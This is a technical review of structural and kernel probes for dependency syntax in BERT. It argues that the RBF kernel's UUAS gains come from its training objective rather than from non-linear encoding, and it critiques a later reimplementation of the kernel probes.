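| Basque | 58.39 | 50.10 | 43.14 | 60.99 | 2.60 |
| English | 57.96 | 59.67 | 41.62 | 62.77 | 4.81 |
| Finnish | 59.90 | 57.12 | 53.14 | 63.08 | 3.18 |
| Korean | 68.63 | 67.58 | 44.48 | 71.87 | 3.24 |
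| Tamil | 48.52 | 54.43 | 44.30 | 56.96 | 8.44 |
| Turkish | 58.87 | 55.29 | 51.77 | 61.67 | 2.80 |

The RBF probe has the highest UUAS in all six languages, and its lead over the linear probe is statistically significant in each. The polynomial probe beats the linear one only in English and Tamil, and in Basque it scores more than 8 points lower. The sigmoid probe has the lowest score in every language. Its English score is below the 48.9% that a left-to-right chain gets on the Penn Treebank, but White and colleagues used a different treebank and give no chain score for it.

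The picture is less clear for DSpr, the rank correlation between predicted and gold distances:

| Language | Linear | Polynomial | Sigmoid | RBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.6737 | 0.5751 | 0.4500 | 0.6937 |
| English | 0.7382 | 0.7635 | 0.6152 | 0.7213 |
| Finnish | 0.7560 | 0.7401 | 0.6201 | 0.7382 |
| Korean | 0.7026 | 0.6966 | 0.3734 | 0.6918 |
| Tamil | 0.5116 | 0.5776 | 0.3836 | 0.5379 |
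| Turkish | 0.6784 | 0.6421 | 0.5557 | 0.6841 |

Here the RBF probe is best only in Basque and Turkish. The linear probe is best in Finnish and Korean, and the polynomial probe in English and Tamil. The RBF probe scores higher than the linear probe in three of the six languages and lower in the rest, never by more than 0.03.

White and colleagues think the shape of the RBF distance may partly explain the split between the UUAS and DSpr results. The probe cannot output tree distances much larger than 2, and it is less sensitive to differences between words that are far apart. Both limits lower DSpr more than UUAS, which depends on the short distances that the RBF probe's training concentrates on.

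The gain in Tamil is about twice the average over the six languages, but it was measured on very little data. ÚFAL, the Charles University institute that maintains the original version of the Tamil treebank, lists 600 sentences, with the first 400 for training. If the UD version keeps that split, White and colleagues had about 320 sentences to train on and 40 to test on. Those 40 sentences would contain roughly 590 edges, so the 8.44-point gain would amount to about 50 edges. A full-size B for multilingual BERT has 589,824 entries, so overfitting is a serious risk with 320 training sentences, and a regulariser could help a great deal. The polynomial probe also gains most over the linear one in Tamil, which would fit that explanation.

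White and colleagues credit the result to the RBF kernel "in conjunction with regularization", but they do not state which regulariser each row of their table used, or whether the linear probe had one. Readers therefore can't tell from the table how much of the result in Tamil, or any other language, comes from the kernel and how much from the regulariser.

The English scores are well below Hewitt and Manning's, as expected for a multilingual model probed at its last layer with fewer training sentences. *75 Languages, 1 Model* (2019) offers a closer comparison. It reports 65.48% for a linear probe on multilingual BERT and the English Web Treebank, 2.7 points above the RBF probe's English score. This gap suggests that ordinary choices about data and training can change the score by more than the kernel did, but it doesn't show that the linear probe is better, because the two set-ups differ.

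### The attention argument

White and colleagues attribute the RBF kernel's improvement to its resemblance to the formula for attention. They conclude that non-linearity alone is not the reason, because the polynomial and sigmoid kernels are also non-linear and neither improves the score consistently. The sigmoid results are weak support for this conclusion, given that kernel's problems.

To decide how much attention word j pays to word i, BERT multiplies h_i by one matrix, K, to get a key, and h_j by another matrix, Q, to get a query. The weight depends on their dot product, where d₂ is the number of entries in each key:

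att(h_i, h_j) ∝ exp((Kh_i)·(Qh_j) / √d₂)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", because BERT rescales the weights so that each word's attention adds up to 1. Now replace both K and Q with B, and assume that Bh_i and Bh_j, our x and y, both have length 1. Then ‖x − y‖² = 1 − 2 x·y + 1 = 2 − 2 x·y. Setting σ² = √d₂ in the RBF kernel gives:

exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2√d₂) = exp(−1/√d₂) · exp(x·y / √d₂)

The first factor on the right is the same for every pair of words, so it cancels out when BERT rescales the weights. The second factor is the attention formula. Under these assumptions, a word's attention to another is their RBF similarity, so it is highest for the words nearest to it in the space that B defines.

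Only the keys need to have equal length. If queries vary in length, the extra factor is the same for every word that a given query is compared with, so it cancels. But a word with a longer key than the others would attract attention from every word in the sentence, near or far, and attention would no longer match distance. BERT does not constrain its keys to have equal length.

Using one matrix for both keys and queries is a stronger assumption. With separate matrices, "near" can attend strongly to "dogs" while "dogs" barely attends to "near". No distance can describe this, because a distance is the same in both directions. Later work gives the assumption some support. *The underlying structures of self-attention* (2025) found that the combined query-key matrix in trained transformers is highly symmetric in models like BERT but strongly directional in models like GPT, so the argument should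 apply less well to the latter. The assumption also requires more than symmetry. If K were equal to −Q, the combined matrix would be perfectly symmetric, but each word would attend most to the words least like it.

The choice σ² = √d₂ is harmless, since changing σ has the same effect as rescaling B. But the derivation treats attention as a single comparison. Each BERT layer has several attention heads, each with its own K and Q, and different heads may pick out different relations. The probe has one B, so at best it matches one head or some average of them.

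White and colleagues also point out that no attention module reads the hidden states of the final layer, which they probed, so it is unclear why an attention-like distance should suit those states. They reply that skip connections, also called residual connections, add each layer's update to its input, which encourages the layer to learn small corrections and leave most of the vector unchanged. The final hidden states should then lie in roughly the same region of the space, with the same shape, as the earlier ones that attention does read. This expectation is based on the architecture, and White and colleagues did not probe the earlier layers, where the argument predicts that the RBF kernel should help at least as much.

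If the argument holds, an RBF-like space would let attention find a word's syntactic neighbours. That would help BERT guess missing words, because words joined by a dependency tend to carry more information about each other than other pairs do, as White and colleagues note from earlier linguistic research. They also suggest that the linear probe's distance may roughly approximate the RBF distance. It does when the distance r is small compared with σ, since the RBF squared distance is then close to r²/σ², which is the linear probe's distance times a constant.

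White and colleagues write in their abstract that the RBF results imply that "at least part of the syntactic knowledge is encoded non-linearly", but in their conclusion they say only that BERT may encode syntactic information non-linearly. They present the link with attention as a hypothesis. They also claim that the kernel makes the probe no more complex than the linear one, provided that the number of parameters is a good measure of complexity.

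## Does the higher score show that syntax is encoded non-linearly?

White and colleagues take the RBF probe's better trees as a sign that BERT stores part of its syntax non-linearly. That inference holds only if the RBF probe can recover trees that a linear probe can't. But it follows from the formula for the RBF distance that a linear probe can produce every tree that an RBF probe of the same size can.

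### The same matrix gives the same tree

For a fixed matrix B, if r² is the linear probe's squared distance between two words, the RBF probe's squared distance is 2 − 2 exp(−r²/2σ²). The exponential shrinks as r² grows, so the RBF distance always rises with the linear distance. Therefore, if one pair of words is further apart than another by the linear measure, it is also further apart by the RBF measure.

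With σ = 1, squared distances of 1, 2 and 3 become about 0.79, 1.26 and 1.55. The table does the same for the imaginary probe's outputs on "Cats near dogs sleep", treated as values of r² and sorted from nearest to furthest:

| Pair | Tree distance | Linear probe, r² | RBF probe, d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats–dogs | 1 | 0.8 | 0.66 |
| near–dogs | 1 | 1.1 | 0.85 |
| Cats–sleep | 1 | 1.4 | 1.01 |
| near–sleep | 3 | 1.9 | 1.23 |
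| dogs–sleep | 2 | 2.3 | 1.37 |
| Cats–near | 2 | 2.6 | 1.45 |

Prim's algorithm starts at "Cats" and adds "dogs" at 0.66, "near" at 0.85 and "sleep" at 1.01, which gives the same three edges as before. DSpr is still 0.74, because a rank correlation uses only the order of the distances.

So for any given B, the two probes have the same spanning tree for every sentence, the same UUAS and the same DSpr. White and colleagues write that kernels give a probe "increased expressivity" without adding parameters, but the RBF kernel adds no expressivity as measured by either UUAS or DSpr.

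The RBF probe scores 62.77% on English, nearly five points above the linear probe that White and colleagues trained. Using the RBF probe's matrix B to measure ordinary Euclidean distance gives the same score, so a better linear probe existed, but training on the linear distance didn't find it. The kernel must therefore improve the score only by changing which B the training arrives at.

(The equality is exact on paper. In 32-bit arithmetic, any pair with r² above roughly 35σ² gets an RBF squared distance that rounds to exactly 2, so the most distant pairs tie. This could cost the RBF probe a little DSpr, and using the same matrix linearly would recover it.)

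It is well known that any change to the edge weights that preserves their order leaves the minimum spanning tree unchanged. *Minimum spanning trees on random networks*, a statistical-physics paper, states this principle in general form. Hewitt and Manning use it in their appendix to show that squaring the distances changes neither the tree nor any of their metrics. Hall Maudslay and colleagues note in a proof that the order of the distances is enough to determine the tree. White and colleagues cite both probing papers but do not apply the principle to their own kernel, where it follows directly from the formula.

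The polynomial and sigmoid kernels are different because they depend on the dot product of two vectors, which can rise or fall as the distance between them grows, so they can reorder pairs. Suppose B gives three words the one-dimensional vectors 1, 0.5 and −1. Under the linear measure, the squared distance from the word at 1 is 0.25 to the word at 0.5 and 4 to the word at −1. With the polynomial kernel (x·y)², the squared distance between x and y becomes (x² − y²)², so those values change to 0.56 and 0. The spanning tree now joins the words at 1 and −1, which the linear tree did not. In the earlier example of the vectors 1 and 3, the sigmoid kernel even put two different words closer together than a word is to itself.

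A higher score from the polynomial probe could therefore reflect trees that the linear probe can't produce with the same matrix. But it beat the linear probe only in English and Tamil. The only kernel that improved UUAS in every language produces the same trees as the linear probe when both use the same matrix.

### What a ceiling of 2 does to training

The two probes do differ in training, because the loss compares the size of the probe's output with the actual tree distance. If Δ is the tree distance between two words, the RBF probe's error on that pair is |Δ − d²|, where d² is always below 2.

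For two linked words, Δ = 1, so the error is zero when exp(−r²/2σ²) = 1/2. Training therefore pushes the length r toward a specific value, given by r² = 2σ² ln 2, or about 1.39σ².

For any other pair, Δ is at least 2, so the output is always too small. The error is then:

Δ − d² = (Δ − 2) + 2 exp(−r²/2σ²)

The only way to reduce it is to increase r², and there is no point at which to stop. The tree distance appears only in the first term, which is a constant that B cannot affect. Two words that are 2 edges apart and two words that are 20 edges apart therefore have the same effect on B if their r² is the same. All that the RBF probe learns from a gold tree is which words are linked. (This is also true if White and colleagues trained on the plain distance, d. Linked words then have the same target length, because 1 is its own square root.)

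The linear probe is trained on every tree distance, with every pair of words weighted equally. In a 30-word sentence, 406 of the 435 pairs are not edges, so 93% of the training signal for B comes from pairs that the spanning tree should not connect.

With the RBF distance, the pressure to separate unlinked words falls off exponentially as they move apart. For the same change in r², training pushes an unlinked pair apart eight times as strongly at the target length for linked words as at twice that length. Prim's algorithm is likely to pick close but unlinked pairs by mistake, so this objective suits UUAS very well.

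It suits DSpr less well, but it still gives the longer distances some order. Two words joined by a path of three links can be at most three link-lengths apart, so when training pushes all the unlinked pairs outward, words with longer paths between them have more room to separate. This may be why the RBF probe, whose training ignores the differences among longer tree distances, still has a DSpr close to the linear probe's.

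The ceiling also means that a perfect copy of the tree is no longer the best solution. The perpendicular construction of Coenen and colleagues gives the linear probe zero error. If σ is set so that the RBF probe correctly outputs 1 for links of length 1, then for "Cats near dogs sleep" it outputs 1, 1.5 and 1.75 for pairs at tree distance 1, 2 and 3, and the errors over the six pairs add up to 2.25. If we straighten the right angles so that the four words lie along a line, the outputs become 1, 1.875 and 1.996, and the total error drops to about 1.25. RBF training would therefore move away from a matrix that reproduced every tree distance exactly.

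White and colleagues use the ceiling and the fading gradient only to explain why the RBF probe does better on UUAS than on DSpr. The same two facts can also explain the UUAS gain itself, even if BERT stores nothing non-linearly.

### The perceptron probe

If the gain comes from training the matrix to separate linked words from unlinked ones, then a linear probe trained for that task should improve too. Hall Maudslay and colleagues had run this experiment a year earlier to find out whether a probe needs a special design or whether a standard parser with equally few parameters would do better.

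Their parser uses the linear probe's distance function and the same matrix B, and only the loss is different. They took it from a 2005 method for training dependency parsers, the structured perceptron. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, later named it the perceptron probe. For a sentence with gold tree t, the loss is:

ℓ(B) = Σ_{(i,j)∈t} d_B(w_i, w_j) − min_{t′} Σ_{(i,j)∈t′} d_B(w_i, w_j)

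The first sum is the total length of the gold tree's edges, measured with the probe's current distances. The second is the total length of the minimum spanning tree, which Prim's algorithm finds. No spanning tree is shorter than the minimum spanning tree, so the loss is never negative, and it is zero when the gold tree is the shortest.

For the imaginary probe, the gold tree's edges add up to 0.8 + 1.1 + 1.4 = 3.3. The minimum spanning tree is the same tree, so the loss is zero and training doesn't change B. The linear structural probe had a loss of 0.34 on this sentence, so its training would have continued to adjust B. Suppose instead that the imaginary probe's distance between "dogs" and "sleep" were only 1.2. The minimum spanning tree would then link "sleep" to "dogs" rather than "Cats", with a total length of 3.1, and the loss would be 3.3 − 3.1 = 0.2. The two edges that both trees share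 cancel out, so only the Cats–sleep and dogs–sleep distances would affect training, which would shorten the first and lengthen the second.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues' explanation of the difference is close to the ceiling argument. The structural probe has to order all the distances correctly to minimise its loss, while the perceptron probe could encode each pair as "near" or "far", and Prim's algorithm would build the tree from that. They argue that a new loss does not make a probe more complex, because complexity in this literature refers to the parameters.

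They tested both probes in nine languages, using the set-up that White and colleagues later reused. The perceptron probe had the higher UUAS in seven of them, leading by 11.1 points in English. The structural probe had the higher DSpr in all nine, and the perceptron probe's DSpr was particularly low in Japanese and Arabic. The researchers suggest this may be because sentences are longer in those treebanks.

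Because the two papers share a model, a layer and a treebank release, their changes to the linear probe are roughly comparable:

| Change to the linear structural probe | English UUAS | Languages with higher UUAS | Languages with higher DSpr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron loss | +11.1 | 7 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| RBF kernel | +4.8 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

In English, switching to the perceptron loss raised UUAS by more than twice as much as switching to the RBF kernel, and the perceptron probe is entirely linear. The RBF kernel's gains are more consistent, since the perceptron probe did not improve UUAS in two languages. However, at least four of the six languages that White and colleagues tested are among the seven where the perceptron probe did improve UUAS. The RBF probe also loses much less DSpr. This fits the two training objectives, since RBF training pushes all unlinked pairs apart, while the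 perceptron loss depends only on pairs linked in the two trees it compares.

The perceptron probe might be able to do better than these scores. Scaling B down lowers the probe's loss without changing any of its trees, and a matrix of zeros has a loss of zero. Hall Maudslay and colleagues chose their settings by the loss on the development set, which may have favoured matrices with small entries over ones that produce more accurate trees.

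A reviewer of Hall Maudslay and colleagues' paper objected that a probe trained to produce trees can't show whether the trees were there "organically". They accept the concern but reply that it applies equally to the structural probe, which trains on the same gold trees converted into distances. Their reply seems right. The ceiling argument extends it to the RBF probe, which trains on the gold distances only to tell edges from non-edges.

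The linear and RBF probes may also differ in regularisation. White and colleagues describe their linear baseline as a re-implementation of Hewitt and Manning's probe, which has no penalty on the matrix B, so their comparison may change both the kernel and the regulariser. A regulariser changes which B the training finds, and a linear probe could use one just as easily.

More recent work also suggests that the choice of task matters. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) trained several kinds of probe on a range of language models and scored them on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. Across models, the structural probe's scores correlate strongly with those of an orthogonal probe, which has more capacity but learns the same distances. They correlate only moderately with those of a probe that learns to identify each word's head. This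 comparison isolates the effect of the task less well than the perceptron comparison does, because the head-word probe differs in form as well as in task.

### Which score should decide?

The RBF and perceptron probes both look better on UUAS than on DSpr, so how much they improve on the linear probe depends on which score we think is right.

DSpr heavily penalises a probe that only separates linked pairs of words from unlinked ones. In a 30-word sentence, such a probe could give all 29 linked pairs the same short distance and the other 406 pairs the same long distance. Its spanning tree would be perfect, but its rank correlation with the gold distances would be only a little over 0.4, even though counting edges along that tree would give every gold distance exactly.

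Hall Maudslay and colleagues applied this correction to their real probes. They turned each set of predicted distances into a tree with Prim's algorithm, recomputed the distances along that tree, and recalculated DSpr. The large gap between the probes almost disappeared. Averaged over the nine languages, the perceptron probe scored 0.0006 higher.

The perceptron probe was not clearly ahead, which is surprising given its lead on UUAS. Hall Maudslay and colleagues attribute this to the errors that remain in its trees, which the recomputed distances make more pronounced. A single wrong edge can change many distances. If the probe attaches "sleep" to "dogs" instead of "Cats", one of the three edges is wrong but three of the six distances change. In a 30-word sentence, attaching a ten-word clause in the wrong place can change the distance between each of its words and each of the other twenty,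 or 200 distances in all. A few such mistakes could cancel the advantage a probe gains by getting many more short links right.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues lean towards UUAS because researchers already know it well from work on parsing, and because it showed a clear difference between the two probes while the corrected DSpr showed none. They also think anyone who introduces a new metric should explain why it is needed.

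Hewitt and Manning's hypothesis covers every pair of words, so UUAS, which only counts edges, can't test it fully. The score should match the claim. UUAS fits the claim that linked words are nearest neighbours in some linear projection of the hidden states, and DSpr fits the claim that the projection preserves the order of all tree distances. A result on one score is then only weak evidence about the other claim. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell roughly follow this rule when they use both probes in the same study, scoring the structural probe on DSpr and the perceptron probe on UUAS. UUAS also pools all kinds of edge, so it can't show whether the RBF kernel helps with long links or only with short ones. Vigneaux and colleagues instead calculate the share of edges recovered for each grammatical relation and each distance between words, which would be a useful way to compare the RBF and linear probes.

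UUAS and DSpr cannot show whether tree distance is a curved function of vector distance. Both depend only on the order of the distances, so a non-linear change of scale that preserves this order leaves them unchanged. Testing for curvature requires looking at the sizes of the distances.

Some researchers do use these sizes directly. Chen and Chin compare the distance between the same two words across different sentence constructions, and find effects of roughly 0.1 to 0.5 on a typical squared distance of 2 to 3. The bend in the RBF probe's distance would alter such results. At σ = 1, an increase in r² from 2.5 to 2.8 would raise the RBF distance by only 0.08.

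### A weaker kind of non-linearity

A good reply is that the RBF probe may find a better B because its curve is closer to the true relation between vector distance and tree distance. The model might place words so that tree distance rises quickly with vector distance at first and then levels off. A linear probe requires the two to be proportional, so it would have to distort B to fit the wrong scale.

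Hewitt and Manning allowed for this possibility. They asked which function of vector distance best matches tree distance, and suggested that the answer might have to do with gradients. If the reply is correct, the relation between vector distance and tree distance is non-linear, but syntax still lies in a flat part of the space, which a linear map can find and where ordinary distances put the words in the right order. This is a much weaker claim than saying that syntax lies along a curved surface that linear maps can't find.

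Even the weaker claim has some problems. White and colleagues' curve can't be right, since it stops at 2 and any sentence of ordinary length contains tree distances well above that. A curve with a higher ceiling could work, but the geometry limits how strongly it can bend, just as it rules out raising the distance to a power below 2 for some trees.

The limit again comes from words with several dependents. If the scale levels off, the squared distance between two dependents of the same head must be more than twice that of a link. For the three dependents of "chase" in "Cats often chase mice", the ratio can be as high as three if they spread out in a plane at 120 degrees to each other. The maximum gets closer to two as the number of dependents grows. With a ceiling of 10 instead of 2, the RBF-shaped curve would need a ratio of about 2.12, which is possible for up to 17 dependents. A gentle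 bend is therefore compatible with the branching of real sentences, provided the ceiling is high enough for their longest paths.

Coenen and colleagues measured uneven edge lengths in BERT-large, from about 1.2 to 2.5 depending on the grammatical relation, but these don't establish whether syntax is encoded non-linearly. With σ = 1, the RBF curve turns 1.2 and 2.5 into 0.90 and 1.43, which are closer together, but it compresses differences of every kind. No curve that keeps rising can map two different lengths to the same tree distance, so a change of scale alone can't account for the variation between relations.

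Another possible explanation for the gain is that BERT encodes direct links between words more reliably than the full set of tree distances, which helps the RBF and perceptron probes find better matrices. A linear probe trained on all the distances has to spread its capacity over hundreds of them per sentence. If it is enough for BERT to place related words close together, there is no obvious reason for words nine links apart to be further from each other than words eight links apart. The gain would then reflect a property of BERT that is compatible with a linear encoding.

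### An experiment that would decide

The first step is to take B from a trained RBF probe, use it to measure ordinary squared distance, and score the trees. The formulas predict identical scores, apart from rounding, so this is mainly a check on the code. It is worth doing because Pal and Pawar were unable to reproduce the original probes. (Their own RBF probe bends each word's vector separately before measuring any distance, so the ordering argument doesn't apply to it.)

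The more informative test is to train a linear probe with the same cap on what it has to learn. For linked words, its error would be |1 − r²|. For all other pairs, the error would be 2 − r² if r² is below 2, and zero otherwise. The probe would only have to place unlinked words at least 2 apart, without distinguishing a tree distance of 5 from one of 15. An exact copy of the tree would have zero error, so the test would not rule out the original hypothesis. Both probes should have the same regulariser, the same amount of tuning and several random starting points.

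If the capped linear probe reached about 62.8% in English, the RBF kernel's advantage would come entirely from the training target. If it stayed near 58%, the smooth shape of the exponential would be helping training, perhaps by concentrating it on the pairs most likely to cause errors. Neither result would show that a linear map cannot recover syntax, since the RBF probe's matrix already gives the higher score when used as a linear map.

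Comparisons of this kind are easy to run because they keep the same hidden states and probe and change only the loss. *LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026) ran one on the graph structure of models' reasoning, not on syntax. It trained a linear probe to order nodes by their depth in the graph, then trained the same probe to predict the depth values. Both versions ordered the nodes well, but the one trained on order was more stable in the final layers. An order-based loss would also help with the question of scale. A researcher could train B on the order of the distances alone and then plot tree distance against r², without assuming a straight line or a curve in advance.

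Evidence that syntax is encoded non-linearly would require a probe that can reorder the distances, such as the polynomial probe or a small neural network, to beat a linear probe trained on the same near-or-far objective. The objectives need to match because the objective alone may raise the score by as much as the 11 points that the perceptron loss added in English.

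## What happened when the non-linear probes were rebuilt?

Pal and Pawar, at the University of Amsterdam, wanted to use White and colleagues' kernel probes on the English BERT models. They could not reproduce the probes, so they built their own from the same three functions and described them in their 2024 preprint.

The complaint that the distance calculation is unclear is only partly fair. White and colleagues give the general formula for a kernel distance and write out the RBF distance in full. But they don't give the value of σ, the constants in the other two kernels or the number of rows in B, so anyone repeating the experiment has to guess them.

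### Bending each word before measuring

Write x and y for Bh_i and Bh_j, as before. The two designs compute:

- White and colleagues: √(κ(x,x) − 2κ(x,y) + κ(y,y))
- Pal and Pawar: ‖f(x) − f(y)‖

Pal and Pawar use a function f that applies a non-linear transformation to each word's vector separately, whereas a kernel κ takes two words at once. Their probes then compare words by ordinary Euclidean distance. The polynomial probe raises x to a power, the sigmoid probe applies tanh to it, and the RBF probe applies a bell-shaped exponential. This is simpler to program than a kernel, and training still adjusts only B.

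The new RBF probe is also different from the 2021 one. It applies a non-linear transformation to each word's vector separately, which can change which pairs of words are closest. The 2021 RBF kernel never does that for a given B. A high score for the new probe therefore doesn't replicate the 2021 result, even though both probes have the same name.

The preprint's project page, *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity*, explains that Pal and Pawar expected the non-linear probes to do better because dependency trees are complex and a non-linear probe might capture that complexity. This isn't a strong reason, because the perpendicular construction of Coenen and colleagues fits any tree exactly using squared Euclidean distance, however much it branches. Whether a linear probe is enough depends on how the model arranges its vectors.

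### The RBF formula as printed

The RBF kernel contains the squared length of x − y. Putting a single word into the same formula gives:

f(x) = exp(−‖x‖² / 2σ²)

The squared length ‖x‖² is one number, so f(x) as printed in the preprint is one number too. The formula places all the words of a sentence on a line between 0 and 1.

When words are points on a line, their minimum spanning tree is always a path that links each word to the next, so no word has more than two neighbours. In "Cats often chase mice", three words depend on "chase", so a path can recover at most two of the three edges.

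Longer sentences have the same problem. A path can recover at most one gold edge at a word that has only one link in the gold tree, and at most two at any other word. If a share L of the words have only one link, a path can recover at most about 1 − L/2 of the edges, which is 70% when L is 60%. L is large in Universal Dependencies because prepositions, articles and auxiliaries are usually leaves of the tree.

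Training would also go wrong. Any two points between 0 and 1 are less than 1 apart, but the tree distance between two different words is at least 1. The usual loss is |Δ − d|, where Δ is the tree distance and d is the probe's output, so it would always equal Δ − d. The tree distances add up to a constant that B can't affect, so training would push every pair of words apart, linked or not, and would find the same B even with randomly shuffled gold trees.

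The RBF probe scored 69.71% on BERT-base. That would be remarkably high for a method that learns nothing from the trees and can only draw paths, so the code almost certainly computes something else. According to the project page, the code is public, but the page doesn't explain how the code applies the function.

### Coordinate by coordinate

The likeliest reading is that the code applies the exponential to each number in x separately:

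f(x)_k = exp(−x_k² / 2σ²)

A word then keeps as many numbers as B has rows, each between 0 and 1. This version can represent trees. Take σ = 1 and suppose that B gives the words of "Cats near dogs sleep" these vectors:

| Word | x = Bh | f(x), rounded |
|---|---|---|
| sleep | (3, 3, 3) | (0.01, 0.01, 0.01) |
| Cats | (0, 3, 3) | (1, 0.01, 0.01) |
| dogs | (0, 0, 3) | (1, 1, 0.01) |
| near | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |

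The right-hand column almost exactly matches the perpendicular construction, with squared distances of about 0.98 for words one edge apart, 1.96 for two edges and 2.93 for three. Because B has 64 rows, this probe's squared distance can rise to nearly 64, while the 2021 kernel's had a ceiling of 2. That ceiling reduced the 2021 kernel's training to telling edges from non-edges, so the same effect can't explain a higher UUAS for this probe.

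A linear probe could use the same B, scaled down by three, and match every distance in this example. The two probes differ when words lie on both sides of zero. Suppose each hidden state were a single number, and three words had the values −3, 0 and 3. A linear probe can only scale these numbers, so it always links the middle word to the other two. The exponential maps −3 and 3 to the same value, 0.01, and 0 to 1, so the spanning tree links the two outer words to each other.

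Real hidden states have hundreds of dimensions, so a linear map could normally fit any one sentence of ordinary length. But a probe has to use the same B for thousands of sentences. If BERT gave words outside a clause either large positive or large negative values, and words inside it values near zero, the coordinate-wise probe could group the outside words together using a single dimension. A linear probe would place the positive and negative words far apart in that dimension and would need other dimensions to compensate.

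The coordinate-wise probe tests whether bending the space gives better trees, which the 2021 RBF kernel could not test. Better trees would not prove that BERT's syntax is non-linear, because limiting each coordinate to the range from 0 to 1 stops any one direction from dominating the distance, and this might help training even if the syntax were perfectly linear. A simple check would be to use the trained B without the exponential. If the trees stayed equally good, the bend would have helped only during training. If they got worse, the result would be harder to interpret, because B was trained with the exponential. The fair comparison is therefore with a linear probe tuned equally carefully.

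### The scores

Pal and Pawar trained their probes on the English Web Treebank, using hidden states from the last layer of BERT-base and BERT-large. These are the UUAS results for the linear probe and for the RBF probe, which they recommend:

| Model, last layer | Linear | RBF | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 66.65 | 69.71 | 3.06 |
| BERT-large | 60.10 | 60.77 | 0.67 |

They give one score for each probe and no significance test, whereas White and colleagues used permutation tests. On a test set with 20,000 edges, the 0.67-point gain for BERT-large would be 134 edges. If the edges were independent, sampling the test sentences would give each score a standard error of about 0.35 points, so this gain could easily be due to chance. A paired test would be more precise because both probes parse the same sentences. The gain for BERT-base would be 612 edges, which is too many to attribute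 to the choice of sentences, but it could still depend on the random starting point or on how much each probe was tuned. Several training runs for each probe would show whether it does.

The last layer is also a poor choice for recovering trees. On the same treebank, Limisiewicz and Mareček's standard linear probe scored 82.3% with BERT-large, about 22 points above the linear score in the table. They mainly used layer 16 of 24, which Diego-Simón and colleagues also used as the best layer for dependencies. Most of the gap probably comes from the choice of layer, though some may come from differences in training.

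For BERT-large, the RBF probe recovered less than one of the missing 22 points. A much larger gain would have suggested that the later layers keep the tree in a form that a linear probe can't read. Either the last layers have dropped much of the syntax, or they hold it in a form that the RBF probe can't read either. A comparison at layer 16 would show whether the RBF probe still adds anything when the linear probe works well, but Pal and Pawar's results don't include one.

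### Trees at layers 3, 6 and 12

Pal and Pawar drew the RBF probe's trees for layers 3, 6 and 12 to see how syntax builds up. They conclude on the project page that the layers gradually encode more syntax until the tree is complete. They add that, as far as they knew, nobody had yet shown how BERT encodes dependencies in every layer.

Drawings of the trees for a few sentences can show what kind of mistake a probe makes, such as attaching a verb to the nearest noun. They can't support a conclusion about every layer, because a sentence whose tree looks better at layer 12 than at layer 6 may be an exception. The idea that the tree is complete only at the last layer also conflicts with the BERT-large scores, which are much higher for a linear probe in the middle layers than at the last.

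Hewitt and Manning had already scored their linear probe on each layer in 2019, and *Derivational Probing* (2025) later used the same probe for a layer-by-layer study of both models. Pal and Pawar add a layer-by-layer look with a non-linear probe. Reporting UUAS for each layer with both probes would have been more informative than the drawings, because it could show whether the non-linear probe helps more at some layers than at others.

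### The strength of a link

Pal and Pawar also divide the probe's distance between two words by their tree distance and call the result the strength of the connection. The idea resembles a visualisation by Coenen and colleagues, who coloured each edge by how far its length departed from the tree distance. They also drew dotted lines between unlinked words that were much closer than expected. They noticed, for example, that prepositions were often unexpectedly close to the words they relate to.

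A ratio of 1 means that the probe's distance is exactly right. A lower ratio means that the words are closer than they should be, and a higher one that they are too far apart. The ratio therefore measures error in a distance, and it is a poor guide to whether the probe would link the two words. The imaginary probe for "Cats near dogs sleep" shows the problem:

| Pair | Probe distance | Tree distance | Ratio | In the predicted tree? |
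|---|---|---|---|---|
| near–sleep | 1.9 | 3 | 0.63 | No |
| Cats–dogs | 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 | Yes |
| near–dogs | 1.1 | 1 | 1.10 | Yes |
| dogs–sleep | 2.3 | 2 | 1.15 | No |
| Cats–near | 2.6 | 2 | 1.30 | No |
| Cats–sleep | 1.4 | 1 | 1.40 | Yes |

Ranked from lowest ratio to highest, the three pairs linked in the predicted tree come second, third and last, so neither a low ratio nor a high one reliably identifies a linked pair. The ratio also requires the gold tree, so nobody can compute it for an unannotated sentence. If a probe's distances have a ceiling, the ratio is lower for distant words regardless of what the probe has learned.

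A better measure of an edge's strength is its margin, which is how much longer the edge could get before the spanning tree dropped it. In the example, removing Cats–sleep leaves "sleep" on its own, and the shortest other edge that reconnects it is near–sleep, at 1.9. Cats–sleep is 1.4 long, so its margin is 0.5. The margins for near–dogs and Cats–dogs are 0.8 and 1.1. Using only the probe, this measure correctly ranks Cats–sleep as the edge most at risk.

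UUAS does penalize false edges, although Pal and Pawar partly justify their measure by claiming that it ignores them. A gold tree and a spanning tree over the same n words both have n − 1 edges, so every false edge takes the place of a true one. (The two counts can differ slightly if the scoring leaves out punctuation but the spanning tree includes it.) However, UUAS penalizes a false edge equally whether the two words are two or ten edges apart in the gold tree, a difference that a drawing can show.

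### Words fed in alone, and GPT-2

In another test, Pal and Pawar gave the model each word on its own, so the hidden states couldn't contain anything about the sentence's structure. A probe can still use general patterns in the language, such as articles attaching to nouns, but it shouldn't do well. Hewitt and Manning's probe scored 26.8% on ELMo's context-free vectors. If a probe produced good trees from isolated words, their accuracy would have to come from the probe and its training.

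The results on GPT-2 were erratic, and the RBF and sigmoid probes behaved unpredictably on single words. One possible cause is the large values in GPT-2's hidden states at the start of a text. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that many language models have enormous values, called massive activations, in a few positions of certain hidden states. In GPT-2, these occur only at the first token. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reported that language models amplify such a token to hundreds or even thousands of times the level of the others.

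In a normal sentence, this affects one word. When a researcher feeds words into GPT-2 one at a time, each word is a first token, so every hidden state contains the massive values. (BERT puts a special marker before every input, so its words never come first.)

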